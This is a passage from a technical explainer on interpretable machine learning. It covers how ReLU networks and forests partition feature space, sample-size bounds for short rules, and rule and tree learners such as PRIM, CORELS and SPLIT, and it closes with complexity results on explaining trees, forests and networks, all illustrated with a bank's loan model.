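Neural networks can also divide the feature space into pieces. Many networks use ReLU units, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) gives an example with two features and two units. One unit outputs x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive, and the other outputs x₂ when x₂ is positive. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0 cut the plane into four regions, one for each combination of units that are on (positive output) and off (zero output). Within each region the combination is fixed, so the network reduces to one linear formula.

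Larger networks work in the same way. Each unit in the first layer cuts the space along a flat surface, and later units cut the resulting regions further. The outcome is a set of many-sided regions called polytopes. The bank's network has four features and 50 units in its first layer. Fifty flat cuts through four-dimensional space, with no special alignment, produce

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 = 251,176 regions

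before the second layer cuts them again. Many of these may lie where no real applicant would ever be.

The regions have few sides. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, counted the sides in networks before and after training and found far fewer than the number of units would allow. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that regions have at most 2d sides on average for d features, however wide or deep the network is, except for a set of weights with probability zero. A box with two bounds on every feature has exactly 2d sides. The bank's network has four features, so its regions have at most eight sides on average, and a four-dimensional box has eight.

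The sides of a box are easier to read than slanted sides because one number describes each, such as an income of 30,000. A slanted side needs a weight for every feature and a threshold. With four features, a box has eight sides and takes 8 numbers to describe, while a region with eight slanted sides takes 40. With 784 features, the figures are 1,568 for a box and about 1.2 million for a region with as many slanted sides.

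In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use the slanted sides as an explanation. Their program finds the region that contains the input, writes it as a list of inequalities, and adds the inequalities that make the chosen class score highest. It then deletes every inequality that follows from the others. The remaining inequalities are exactly true of the network, but each one can involve every feature. They also cover only one region, and Woods and colleagues consider listing every region generally infeasible even for small networks.

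Villani and Schoots trained a small network on two measurements from the iris data and found that the test flowers lay in five regions. They replaced each region with the smallest box around it, but warned that such boxes are coarse and become less faithful as the number of features grows.

As the number of features grows, a region can fill a rapidly shrinking share of the smallest box around it. Suppose no feature can be negative and the features must add up to at most 1. With two features, the region is a triangle that fills half of its box, which is a square. With d features, the region fills only 1/d! of its box, where d! means 1 × 2 × … × d. That is about 4% with four features and less than one part in three million with ten. The box is easy to read, but most of it lies in other regions, where the network uses different formulas.

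The bank could use the largest box inside the region instead. Everything in that box does follow the region's formula, but with four features the box covers only about 9% of the region. Without more boxes, the rest of the region has no explanation of this kind.

### What happens when trees overlap

Random forests have no slanted sides, because every endpoint of every tree, called a leaf, is a box. A prediction, though, combines one leaf from each tree. Suppose the bank has three very small trees:

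- Tree A predicts repayment if income is at least 30,000, and default otherwise.
- Tree B predicts repayment if debt is at most 35%, and default otherwise.
- Tree C predicts repayment if years in the job are 5 or more, and default otherwise.

The applicant from the loan example, with an income of 42,000, debts of 30% and three years in the job, gets two votes to one for repayment. The three leaves that contain this applicant overlap in another box, which covers incomes of at least 30,000, debts of at most 35% and less than five years in the job. Every applicant in that box gets the same votes from the same trees.

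The three trees have six leaves in total, but laid over one another they divide the space into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes. The forest predicts repayment when an applicant passes at least two of the three tests. That happens in four of the boxes, and three rules cover them, one for each pair of tests. So the number of boxes makes the forest look more complicated than it is.

Even after this simplification, the number of rules soon becomes unmanageable. With 21 such trees, each testing a different feature, there are 42 leaves and 2,097,152 pieces. An applicant now needs to pass any 11 of the 21 tests, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11. A decision set that exactly reproduces the forest's "repay" predictions needs a separate rule, with 11 conditions, for each of these combinations. "Predict repayment if the applicant passes at least 11 tests" is a much better explanation of this forest, but it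 works only because every tree has one test and an equal vote. The trees in an ordinary forest have many tests each, so no such shortcut is normally available, and finding a short explanation can be computationally hard.

Having fewer features limits the growth but doesn't stop it. If each of the bank's 500 trees splits on one threshold, with 125 different thresholds for each of the four features, together they cut the space into 126⁴ pieces, or about 252 million.

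The intrinsic dimension of the data does matter here. Suppose all applicants lie on a single curve along which each feature only rises or only falls. The curve can cross each of the 500 thresholds only once, so it passes through at most 501 of the 252 million pieces. For these applicants, the forest behaves like a list of at most 501 intervals along the curve. To use that list, someone would have to find the curve and explain what a position on it means. A new applicant off the curve could also land in a piece with no training data.

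### How much data a short rule needs

Dimension also has a statistical meaning, which describes the family of models an algorithm can choose from. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, for every way of labeling them "yes" or "no", some model in the family gets every label right. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, including chance patterns, so it needs more data before a good fit suggests that the model will work on new cases.

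For boxes that predict "yes" inside and "no" outside, the VC dimension is 2d, where d is the number of features. Boxes can label 2d points in every possible way if two points lie on each axis, at +1 and −1, because moving one side of the box includes or excludes one point without affecting the others. This is impossible with 2d + 1 points. For each feature, choose a point with the lowest value and one with the highest, which gives at most 2d points and leaves at least one over. Any box that contains the chosen points also contains the rest, so no box can label all the chosen points "yes" and a remaining point "no".

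Boxes on the bank's four features have a VC dimension of 8, which falls to 4 if the bank fixes in advance which two features a rule may use. Classifiers that compare a weighted sum of d features with a threshold have a VC dimension of d + 1, or 5 for the bank. They are therefore statistically simpler than boxes on the same four features, but not necessarily easier to read, because VC dimension doesn't measure readability.

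Usually the algorithm also chooses which features to use, and a counting argument shows what that costs. Suppose each feature allows 20 possible tests, and some rule in the family classifies every case correctly. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of cases has less than a 0.95^m chance of fitting m random training cases perfectly. Multiplying this by the number of rules limits the chance that any bad rule survives. To keep that chance below 5%, these numbers of cases are enough:

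| Features available | Exactly 3 conditions | Up to one condition on every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 340 | about 670 |
| 1,000 | about 620 | about 61,000 |

Learning a rule with three conditions from a hundred times as many features takes less than twice as much data. Short rules have this advantage even when the data has many dimensions, provided the training cases resemble future ones. If no short rule fits perfectly, the bank needs more cases. The argument also gives no reason to expect that an accurate short rule exists.

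These figures are for one rule, and a model with many boxes can fit far more patterns. For the ten-digit model, which has 1.43 million conditions, the same calculation would give a requirement of more than 100 million images, while MNIST has 60,000 for training. The boxes still correctly classified 94.8% of the test images they covered, so a model can do well with far less data than the guarantee requires.

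## How rule and box models are learned from data

Even with enough loan records to trust a short rule, the bank still has to find one. From 122 candidate conditions, such as "missed payments are 3 or more", a program could build about 25 billion decision lists of five rules, and far more of six. Learning algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this many possibilities. A greedy algorithm takes the option that looks best at each step and ignores the rest. An exact algorithm also skips most lists, but only after proving that none of them can be the best. Other methods sample lists at random with a preference for short ones, or learn hundreds of rules and add up their votes.

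### Peeling a box

PRIM, the patient rule induction method, searches for a box in which some outcome is unusually common. It starts with a box around all the data and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest average outcome inside the box. Friedman and Fisher (1999), in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, contrasted this patient approach with the greedy strategies of most rule learners.

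Suppose the bank has 1,000 past loans, including 200 defaults, and wants to find a high-risk group. It sets the slice size to 10%, so the first slice holds 100 loans. With three features, income, debt and years in the job, there are six slices to compare:

| Slice removed | Defaults in the slice | Default rate in the remaining 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest debt | 7 | 21.4% |
| Highest income | 8 | 21.3% |
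| Most years in the job | 12 | 20.9% |
| Fewest years in the job | 30 | 18.9% |
| Lowest income | 38 | 18.0% |
| Highest debt | 45 | 17.2% |

Removing the loans with the lowest debt leaves the highest default rate, so PRIM makes that cut. If the lowest remaining debt is 6% of income, the box's first condition is "debt is at least 6%". PRIM then compares all six sides again, using slices of 90 loans, a tenth of what remains. It continues until the box reaches a minimum size that the user has set.

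Each PRIM cut removes a tenth of the data still in the box, so shrinking the box to a tenth of the full dataset takes 22 cuts. A decision tree that halves the data with every question gets there in four. Goh and Rudin (2014), in *Box Drawings for Learning with Imbalanced Data*, classify PRIM as greedy too, and it does make each cut without looking ahead. But a bad cut removes only a tenth of the data in the box, whereas a bad first question in a tree affects everything below it.

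After peeling stops, PRIM can reverse cuts that went too far. Suppose the box has shrunk to 100 loans with 60 defaults. If the ten loans just outside one side include seven defaults, pasting them back raises the default rate from 60% to 60.9%, so PRIM keeps them. This step may matter little in practice. *REDS* (2019), which uses PRIM to find out when a simulation produces a certain result, omits pasting because it made no significant difference in tests. *REDS* chooses among the successive boxes by their average outcome on separate validation data, which guards against choosing a box that fits only chance patterns.

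To find a second high-risk group, PRIM removes the loans in the first box and starts again. It doesn't guarantee that any of its boxes is the best one. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) notes that the method can fail when there are many features and two or more separate peaks. Goh and Rudin also found it extremely slow. But it can find small groups that a decision tree overlooks. *StatPatternRecognition*, which describes a software package for particle physics, gives an example with two small clusters hidden among evenly scattered points. A decision tree easily found the larger cluster but typically missed the smaller one. The box search could find both, though the results depended on the settings, and the most significant box was the eleventh it found.

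PRIM suits problems that call for a threshold rather than a prediction for every case. *Machine learning approaches to identify thresholds in a heat-health warning system context* (2021) uses it to decide when a warning system should raise an alarm. Only high values are dangerous in this setting, so PRIM removes only low values, and the resulting box is a list of lower limits. The settings allowed boxes with as few as five heatwave days, which is very little data for setting a limit.

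### Learning one rule at a time

Covering algorithms learn one rule, remove the cases it covers, and repeat on the rest. Peter Clark and Tim Niblett's CN2, from 1989, builds each rule by adding one condition at a time. It keeps several of the best unfinished rules at each step, so a condition that looks second-best can still end up in the final rule. When no addition helps, CN2 adds the best rule to its list and removes the cases it covers. It stops when it can't find another statistically significant rule.

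These methods tend to produce long models because they evaluate each rule by itself. Suppose boxes X and Y each contain a different 50 of 100 defaults. A third box, Z, contains 30 of the defaults in X and 30 of those in Y. None of the boxes contains a repaid loan. A covering algorithm takes Z first because it contains the most defaults, 60, and then needs both X and Y to cover the remaining 40. It never rechecks whether Z is necessary, so it ends up with three rules when X and Y would have been enough.

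The later rules are also learned from less data. If the first three rules cover 165 of the bank's 200 defaults, the program has to learn the remaining rules from the other 35. Some of these loans went bad for reasons the bank never recorded, so a rule that picks them out may describe a coincidence.

William Cohen designed RIPPER, published in 1995, to limit both problems. It grows a rule on two thirds of the available cases, then removes conditions if the shorter rule does better on the other third. It stops adding rules when the description of the model and its mistakes becomes too long. Finally, it tries to replace or revise each rule in turn. This usually shortens the model, but the bank still can't tell from RIPPER's output whether a shorter list would be as accurate.

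### Ruling out decision lists unseen

CORELS can answer that question for some problems. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed it to find the decision list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it prevents mistakes on more than 1% of the training cases. The fallback at the end of the list is free. Suppose the bank is comparing two lists on its 1,000 loans:

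| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 | 3 |
| Mistakes | 150 | 128 |
| Score with λ = 0.01 | 0.150 + 0.01 = 0.160 | 0.128 + 0.03 = 0.158 |
| Score with λ = 0.02 | 0.150 + 0.02 = 0.170 | 0.128 + 0.06 = 0.188 |

List B scores better at the lower value of λ and list A at the higher one. They tie when λ is 0.011. The bank can't determine the right value from loan data, however much it has, because λ expresses how much accuracy the bank would give up for a shorter list.

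CORELS builds lists from the top down. The first rule that applies to a loan decides its classification, so later rules cannot correct a mistake made by earlier ones. The mistakes of an unfinished list, plus the penalty for its rules, therefore set a minimum score for every list that starts the same way. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.01 per rule, the best score so far is 0.158, and two opening rules already misclassify 140 of 1,000 loans. Every list that begins with those two rules scores at least 0.140 + 0.02 = 0.160, so the program can discard all of these lists. With 122 candidate conditions, this one calculation rules out about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules.

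If the two opening rules misclassify 130 loans, their minimum is 0.150, which is still below 0.158. But a third rule would raise it to 0.160, so CORELS checks the two-rule list itself and discards every longer version.

Several other shortcuts help:

- A rule that decides fewer than 10 of the 1,000 loans can't prevent 10 mistakes, so it can't be worth its price of 0.01.
- If two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same loans undecided. Only the one with fewer mistakes can lead to the best list.
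- When borrowers with identical features had different outcomes, every possible list gets some of them wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable mistakes to the minimum score.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on records of re-arrests in Florida, with 122 candidate conditions. By their calculation, the program takes about 36 seconds to find the best list and prove that it is the best. Checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. Without the shortcut for identical cases, the search took more than 180 times as long and ran out of memory before finishing.

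The price of a rule also has a large effect on the running time. In another test, CORELS predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they had stopped and frisked:

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

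Most of the running time was spent proving that the list was the best possible. Someone who doesn't need the proof can stop early and will often already have the best list, but can't be sure of it.

The guarantee applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions. In these experiments, each condition combined at most two tests on features, so a better list with three tests in one rule could exist. CORELS also works only with yes-or-no features, so users must first divide incomes and ages into ranges.

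### Faster searches for the best tree

Decision trees have the same problem on a larger scale. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with four levels of questions, a figure that *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. The usual algorithms, CART and C4.5, are greedy, which means that at each point they choose the question that gives the best immediate separation of the classes.

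Greedy algorithms can fail badly. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true, and each feature is true for half the borrowers, independently of the other. Splitting on one feature and then the other would separate the classes perfectly, but splitting on either alone leaves a default rate of 50% in both branches, so a greedy algorithm finds no benefit in either split. If an irrelevant third feature happens to be slightly correlated with default in the sample, the algorithm splits on that instead. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst cases a greedy tree is hardly more accurate than random guessing, while a method that looks ahead is almost perfect.

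Exact methods rely on the first question dividing a tree into two separate problems. They solve each one, add up the mistakes, and store the answers in case another order of questions leads to the same group of cases. Like CORELS, they also use minimum scores to discard branches.

*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) extended this approach to numbers that haven't been divided into ranges. Suppose a split at debts of 35% leads to 20 more mistakes than the best tree so far. Moving the split to 36% changes the branch only for applicants with debts between 35% and 36%. If there are 20 or fewer of them, the new split can't produce a better tree, so the program, ConTree, skips it. On trees with three levels, ConTree was on average 63 times faster than the previous best method. With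 four levels, it finished within four hours on 12 of 16 data sets, but one of these, with only 1,552 cases, took more than three hours.

Babbar's group gave up the guarantee of finding the best tree to gain speed. They had noticed that in nearly optimal trees, the questions near the bottom are usually the ones a greedy algorithm would choose. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches the top levels thoroughly, assuming greedy choices below them, and then improves the lower levels. On bike rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact method, and produced trees that were about as accurate and as small. On the training data, its tree never scores worse than a greedy tree built under the same limits.

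*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) speeds up the search for the best tree by merging identical records. If a tree may use only ten yes-or-no features to predict one of two classes, there are at most 2,048 different records, however large the dataset is. The program stores each distinct record once, with a count of how often it occurs. This made an exact search up to 121 times faster and gave the same best tree for those ten features. Choosing which features to keep is still guesswork, so a better tree may exist that uses some of the features left out.

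Researchers disagree about how much this computation helps. Angelino and colleagues think interpretable models have to be so small that they need heavy optimisation, and that shortcuts produce inaccurate or bulky ones. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points out that when researchers can compute the best tree, the greedy tree is often the best or close to it. Babbar and colleagues cite an average accuracy gap of one to two percentage points, and up to ten on some data sets. Brita and colleagues found that optimal trees had a 5% advantage over CART on new cases. However, they held both methods to the same small size, which puts greedy trees at a disadvantage because extra questions later in the tree can often make up for poor early ones. The benefit of exact search is therefore greatest when the tree has to be very short. On the re-arrest data, CORELS was not significantly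 more accurate than CART or RIPPER, but it did prove that no better list existed among the candidates.

### Probabilities, overlaps and rare cases

Bayesian rule lists, which Benjamin Letham and colleagues published in 2015, replace λ with a prior, the plausibility assigned to each list before seeing the data. One part of the prior depends on the list's length. If the bank expects about three rules and uses a Poisson distribution, a common formula for counts, a list of three rules is 83 times as plausible in advance as a list of nine. On length alone, the longer list must make the observed repayments and defaults more than 83 times as probable to be preferred. Another part favours rules with few conditions.

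The program explores lists by making random changes, such as adding, removing or moving a rule, and spends more time on lists that are more probable given the prior and the data. Each rule in the finished list gives a probability instead of only a class. If 30 of the 40 borrowers under a rule repaid, and every repayment rate was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is 31/42, or 74%. If 3 out of 4 repaid, it is 4/6, or 67%, which is closer to 50% because there is less evidence. Angelino and colleagues object that nobody can tell how far such a list is from the best one, since a random search may never reach it.

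Bayesian rule sets apply the same idea to unordered rules. The rules usually all predict the same class, and a case that satisfies none of them is assigned to the other class.

In a falling rule list, each rule must predict a lower risk than the one above it, so the people at greatest risk come first. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains how to set up learning such a list as an exact optimization problem, with variables for which rules to use, their order and the prediction for each training case. This order makes it easier to decide whom to help first, but it excludes some lists that might be more accurate.

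Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec designed an algorithm that learns decision sets by scoring a whole set on seven criteria. A set scores higher if it has few rules, short rules, little overlap between rules for the same class, little overlap between rules for different classes, and at least one rule for every class. The other two criteria, which concern accuracy, are how few cases the rules cover wrongly and how many cases at least one rule covers correctly.

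Improving on one of these aims can mean doing worse on another. In the bank's decision set, the rule about job tenure conflicted with the rule about low income. Adding "years in the job are fewer than 5" to the low-income rule removes that conflict but makes the rule one condition longer. Whether the program makes the change depends on how someone has weighted overlap and length, and there are seven such weights to choose. Lakkaraju and colleagues could guarantee a score at least two fifths of the best possible, because each added rule brings less benefit as the set grows. That guarantee is weak compared with the one CORELS gives, though the actual score may be much higher.

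Rare outcomes need different weights altogether. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that never predicts fraud is 99% accurate. A box that contains 80 of the frauds and 300 honest payments is only 96.8% accurate, although it is far more useful. Goh and Rudin's method, Exact Boxes, maximises

frauds inside the boxes + c × honest payments outside them − a charge for each box,

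where c is a number below 1. With c at 0.01, the model without boxes scores 99, while the single box scores 80 + 96 = 176 before the charge. Like CORELS, Exact Boxes can in principle find the best solution, but Goh and Rudin usually stopped it after 30 to 90 minutes without a proof.

They also wrote a faster program, Fast Boxes, which starts by sorting only the rare cases into clusters. It draws the tightest box around each cluster, then uses a formula to move every side outwards according to the cases nearby. Finally, it extends each side until it almost touches a case of the other class. If there are no such cases in one direction, it drops that bound, which makes the rule shorter.

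Fast Boxes was among the worst methods tested when the classes were of similar size and among the best when one was rare. On abalone data with 129 common cases for every rare one, two standard tree algorithms always produced a model that predicted a single class, while Fast Boxes did so 35% of the time. Exact Boxes matched or beat Fast Boxes on all eight data sets used to compare them, often by a wide margin. But none of these data sets had more than three common cases for every rare one, so they provide little evidence of how Exact Boxes handles truly rare outcomes.

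### Adding up rules from a forest

The trees in a forest also contain a large supply of ready-made rules. RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, collects these rules and gives each one a weight. The prediction is a starting value plus the weights of all the rules that apply. With four rules, the bank's model might look like this:

- Start at 0.50.
- Add 0.20 if debt is at most 35%.
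- Add 0.15 if income is at least 30,000 AND years in the job are 5 or more.
- Subtract 0.30 if missed payments are 3 or more.
- Subtract 0.10 if income is at least 60,000 AND debt is above 50%.

The applicant with an income of 42,000, debts of 30%, three years in the job and one missed payment gets 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

To choose the weights, RuleFit minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those rules from the model. But λ here penalises the size of the weights, while in CORELS it penalises the number of rules. A hundred rules with weights of 0.01 add the same penalty as one rule with a weight of 1, so the finished model can easily keep many rules.

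A model that sums many rules becomes unreadable well before it becomes hard to calculate. Each rule is clear by itself, but no single rule decides the case, and one feature may appear in dozens of rules. If the applicant's income rose to 62,000, some rules would start to apply and others would stop, depending on debt, job tenure and missed payments. The 46-rule model for taking children off ventilators is a sum of this kind.

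SIRUS, from Clément Bénard and colleagues in 2021, keeps the rules that appear in more than a set share of a forest's trees and averages their predictions. The trees can split a feature only at a few fixed points, such as the values that divide the data into tenths, so different trees can produce exactly the same rule. The result is usually a short list of simple rules that changes less when the data change, though the fixed splits may reduce accuracy somewhat.

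### Cut-points and unstable rules

Any rule about income needs a cutoff, and most algorithms consider only some of the possible ones. If the bank's 1,000 borrowers all differ on all four features, each feature can be split in 999 places, which gives 3,996 possible yes-or-no questions. Splitting each feature at only ten places leaves 40. For an exact search of trees with three levels, this reduces the worst-case number of subproblems by a factor of about a million. Brita and colleagues found that trees that could split anywhere were on average 0.7% more accurate on new cases than optimal trees limited to coarse ranges.

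That is a small loss, but the choice of ranges also affects what a rule appears to show. The re-arrest data came with three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Angelino and colleagues divided the younger people more finely, into 18–20, 21–22 and 23–25. A rule about people aged 18 to 20 could appear in their lists only because of that decision, and a reader can't tell from the rule whether the limit of 20 came from the data or from the researchers. Babbar and colleagues take their possible splits from an ensemble of trees trained beforehand. The final tree still fully accounts for its own predictions, but the numbers that can appear in it come from a model that nobody reads.

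The exact bounds in Fast Boxes depend on individual training cases, as they do in Snyder and colleagues' boxes. One of Goh and Rudin's boxes identifies a type of window glass partly by an aluminium value below 1.7897, and a few more glass samples could easily have moved that limit.

The choice of features can change too. In the peeling example, removing the lowest debts beat removing the highest incomes by a single default. If two of the defaulters with the highest incomes had repaid, PRIM would have cut income first. It might well have cut debt next and arrived at a similar box, but a tree with a different first split can look completely different.

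Exact search doesn't solve this problem. List B beat list A by 0.002 when λ was 0.01, so if list B had made three more mistakes in 1,000 loans, the program would have proved that list A was the best instead. Angelino and colleagues did find stable lists on the re-arrest data. They ran CORELS on ten training samples and got essentially two lists, one of which had an extra rule. With only age and prior convictions as features, it found the same list all ten times. However, any two of these samples shared eight ninths of their cases, so this was a mild test, and the lists varied more when a lower λ allowed them to grow.

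Finding only the best model also doesn't show how many others came close. In FICO's data on home equity loans, Babbar and colleagues found at least 528 trees whose combined score for mistakes and size was within 0.01 of the best, although some of them may apply the same tests in a different order. Models of a given kind that do nearly as well as the best one are called the Rashomon set. PRAXIS, a program that Heile and colleagues published in 2026, finds almost all of this set far faster than earlier methods and lets people choose from it. The bank could pick a tree that uses only features it can verify, or one that a loan officer finds sensible. An applicant who read that tree would know exactly how the bank had decided, but another tree with nearly the same score might have approved a loan that this one refused.

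## What proofs and logical checks show about explaining rules, trees and forests

An applicant who reads the bank's decision tree can see how the bank reached its decision, but not always which facts the decision depended on. Suppose an applicant has an income of 42,000, debts of 30%, eight years in the job and one missed payment. Their path has three conditions: at most two missed payments, an income of at least 30,000 and debts of at most 35%. Income is on the path, but the tree would predict repayment for this applicant at any income, because below 30,000 it checks job tenure instead, and eight years is long enough to pass.

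A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. This applicant has two. The first consists of missed payments, income and debt, the features on the path. The second consists of missed payments, debt and years in the job, and reading the path alone would not reveal it. Both are also abductive explanations, meaning that dropping any feature from either one would break the guarantee.

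### Measuring interpretability by computation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues used questions of this kind to measure interpretability in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They count a kind of model as more interpretable if a computer can answer the questions about it more easily. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the idea from single predictions to whole models.

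Barceló and colleagues worked with two classes and yes-or-no features, such as whether debt is at most 35%. They studied four questions:

- Is a given set of features a sufficient reason for this prediction?
- Does the prediction have a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- Could changing at most k features reverse the prediction?
- If some features stay fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a given class?

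For a single tree, a program can answer the first question by checking whether the fixed values block the path to every endpoint with the opposite prediction. The bank's tree has three endpoints that predict default, so three checks are enough. A tree with 1,000 endpoints needs fewer than 1,000 checks. To find the smallest change that reverses a prediction, the program counts how many features would have to change to reach each opposite endpoint and takes the lowest count.

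Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P, or solvable in polynomial time, if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question about reversing a prediction is in NP, because a "yes" can be checked by making the proposed changes and running the model again. coNP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "no" has such a proof. Whether three features guarantee repayment is in coNP, because one applicant who has the same three values but is predicted to default proves that they don't.

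A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The hardness results below all depend on this assumption or a similar one. Two other classes, Σ₂ᵖ and #P, are probably harder still. Even checking a proposed answer to a Σ₂ᵖ problem can be a coNP problem, and #P contains counting problems.

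Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the comparison to ensembles, which are groups of models that vote, such as random forests. Together the two papers give this picture:

| Question | One tree | One linear model | Many trees voting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
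| Is there one with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Could k changes reverse the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| How many combinations lead to this class? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every question is easier to answer for a single tree than for a forest or a neural network, as is commonly believed. Less predictably, the forest is in the same complexity class as the network on every question. The ranking of trees and linear models, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, depends on the question. Counting is easier for trees, while finding the shortest sufficient reason is easier for linear models.

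The shortest reason for a prediction, meaning the fewest features that guarantee it, is hard to find even for a single decision tree because those features must rule out every leaf with the opposite prediction. One feature may rule out several leaves, but the best choice for some leaves may not help with the rest. For a linear model, a program can simply rank the features by how strongly each supports the prediction, then fix them in that order until the remaining features cannot change it. By this measure, a linear model is more interpretable than a tree even if it weighs 784 pixels, though few people who had to read it would agree.

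### Many trees, small trees and two weighted sums

A forest is harder to check than a tree because no single endpoint decides the prediction. To refute a claimed sufficient reason, a program has to find one endpoint in each tree such that the endpoints all overlap, fit the fixed values and together win the vote for the other class. Each added tree multiplies the number of combinations. With 20 endpoints per tree, three trees have 8,000 combinations and ten have about 10 trillion.

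Bassan and colleagues' positive results also come from this calculation. For any fixed number of trees, a program can check a sufficient reason, find the smallest change that reverses the prediction and count combinations in polynomial time. Only finding the shortest sufficient reason remains hard, as it already is for one tree.

Making the trees smaller does not help if there are many of them. A forest might have 199 trees, 99 of which always vote for default. Each of the other 100 votes for default only when an applicant gives three particular answers, such as "no" to owning a home, "yes" to being self-employed and "no" to having a guarantor. One default vote from these 100 trees is then enough for a majority. To find out whether the forest would ever predict repayment, a program has to look for an applicant who avoids all 100 combinations. When the number of questions and combinations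 can grow, this is a standard NP-complete problem, even though no tree asks more than three questions. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the voting, not the size of the trees.

With linear models, two are enough to make the problem hard. Suppose each "yes" answer adds some number of points, and one model votes for repayment if the total is at least 1,000,000, the other if it is at most 1,000,000. Both vote for repayment only when the total is exactly 1,000,000. Deciding whether any selection of the numbers adds up to that total is the subset sum problem, which is also NP-complete. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can solve it quickly by keeping a table of the totals it can reach.

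Bassan and colleagues recommend that people who want explanations use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes the explanation easier to compute, but a person would struggle to follow even one deep tree.

### Conditions that a tree path does not need

The comparison so far favours single trees, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that trees and rule lists also need explaining. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and, without a computer, find a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction and includes no unnecessary ones. They argue that even the simplest models usually fail this test.

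One of their examples is a tree that predicts from five squares of a finished game of noughts and crosses whether X has won:

- Is there an X in the middle? If yes, predict a win.
- If no, is there an X in the top left?
  - If yes, is there an X in the bottom left? If yes, predict a win. If no, predict a win only if there is an X in the top right.
  - If no, is there an X in the bottom right? If no, predict no win.
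    - If yes, is there an X in the bottom left? If yes, predict a win. If no, predict a win only if there is an X in the top right.

When X holds the two right-hand corners and none of the other three squares, the path to "win" tests all five squares. But the two right-hand corners are enough, because the tree predicts a win for all eight ways of filling the other three. Six of the tree's eight paths include at least one square that is unnecessary for the prediction.

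Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, took this tree from earlier work on optimal sparse trees, so poor training does not explain its unnecessary conditions. They also proved that even the smallest possible tree for a task can have paths with any number of unnecessary features. For example, suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. The tree has to check the signs one at a time, so an applicant who has only the tenth gets a path with ten conditions, although that sign alone is enough for a refusal. Checking the signs in a different order would only give the long path to a different applicant.

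An unnecessary condition can mislead as well as lengthen an explanation. In another of Izza and colleagues' examples, a tree predicts re-arrest for anyone up to 25 with at least two prior offences, whatever their juvenile record. For a 25-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes, the path still includes "no juvenile crimes", so a reader might think that a clean juvenile record counted against this person.

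A program can remove such conditions in polynomial time by freeing one feature at a time and checking whether any opposite endpoint becomes reachable. If one does, the program fixes the feature again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature out. The result is always an abductive explanation, though not necessarily the shortest. If X holds the middle and both bottom corners, freeing the middle first leaves the two corners as the explanation, while freeing the corners first leaves only the middle square.

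Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how many of the conditions in an explanation read directly from a model were unnecessary. They used trees six or eight levels deep from the commercial tool Interpretable AI, and decision lists from CN2. On many data sets, at least some cases had no unnecessary conditions, but on the worst ones, about 60% of the conditions in the average case were unnecessary with the trees and about 50% with the lists. They also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease whose longest paths have 19 tests, and found that at least ten of the tests on one of those paths were unnecessary.

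### Why a late rule depends on the earlier ones

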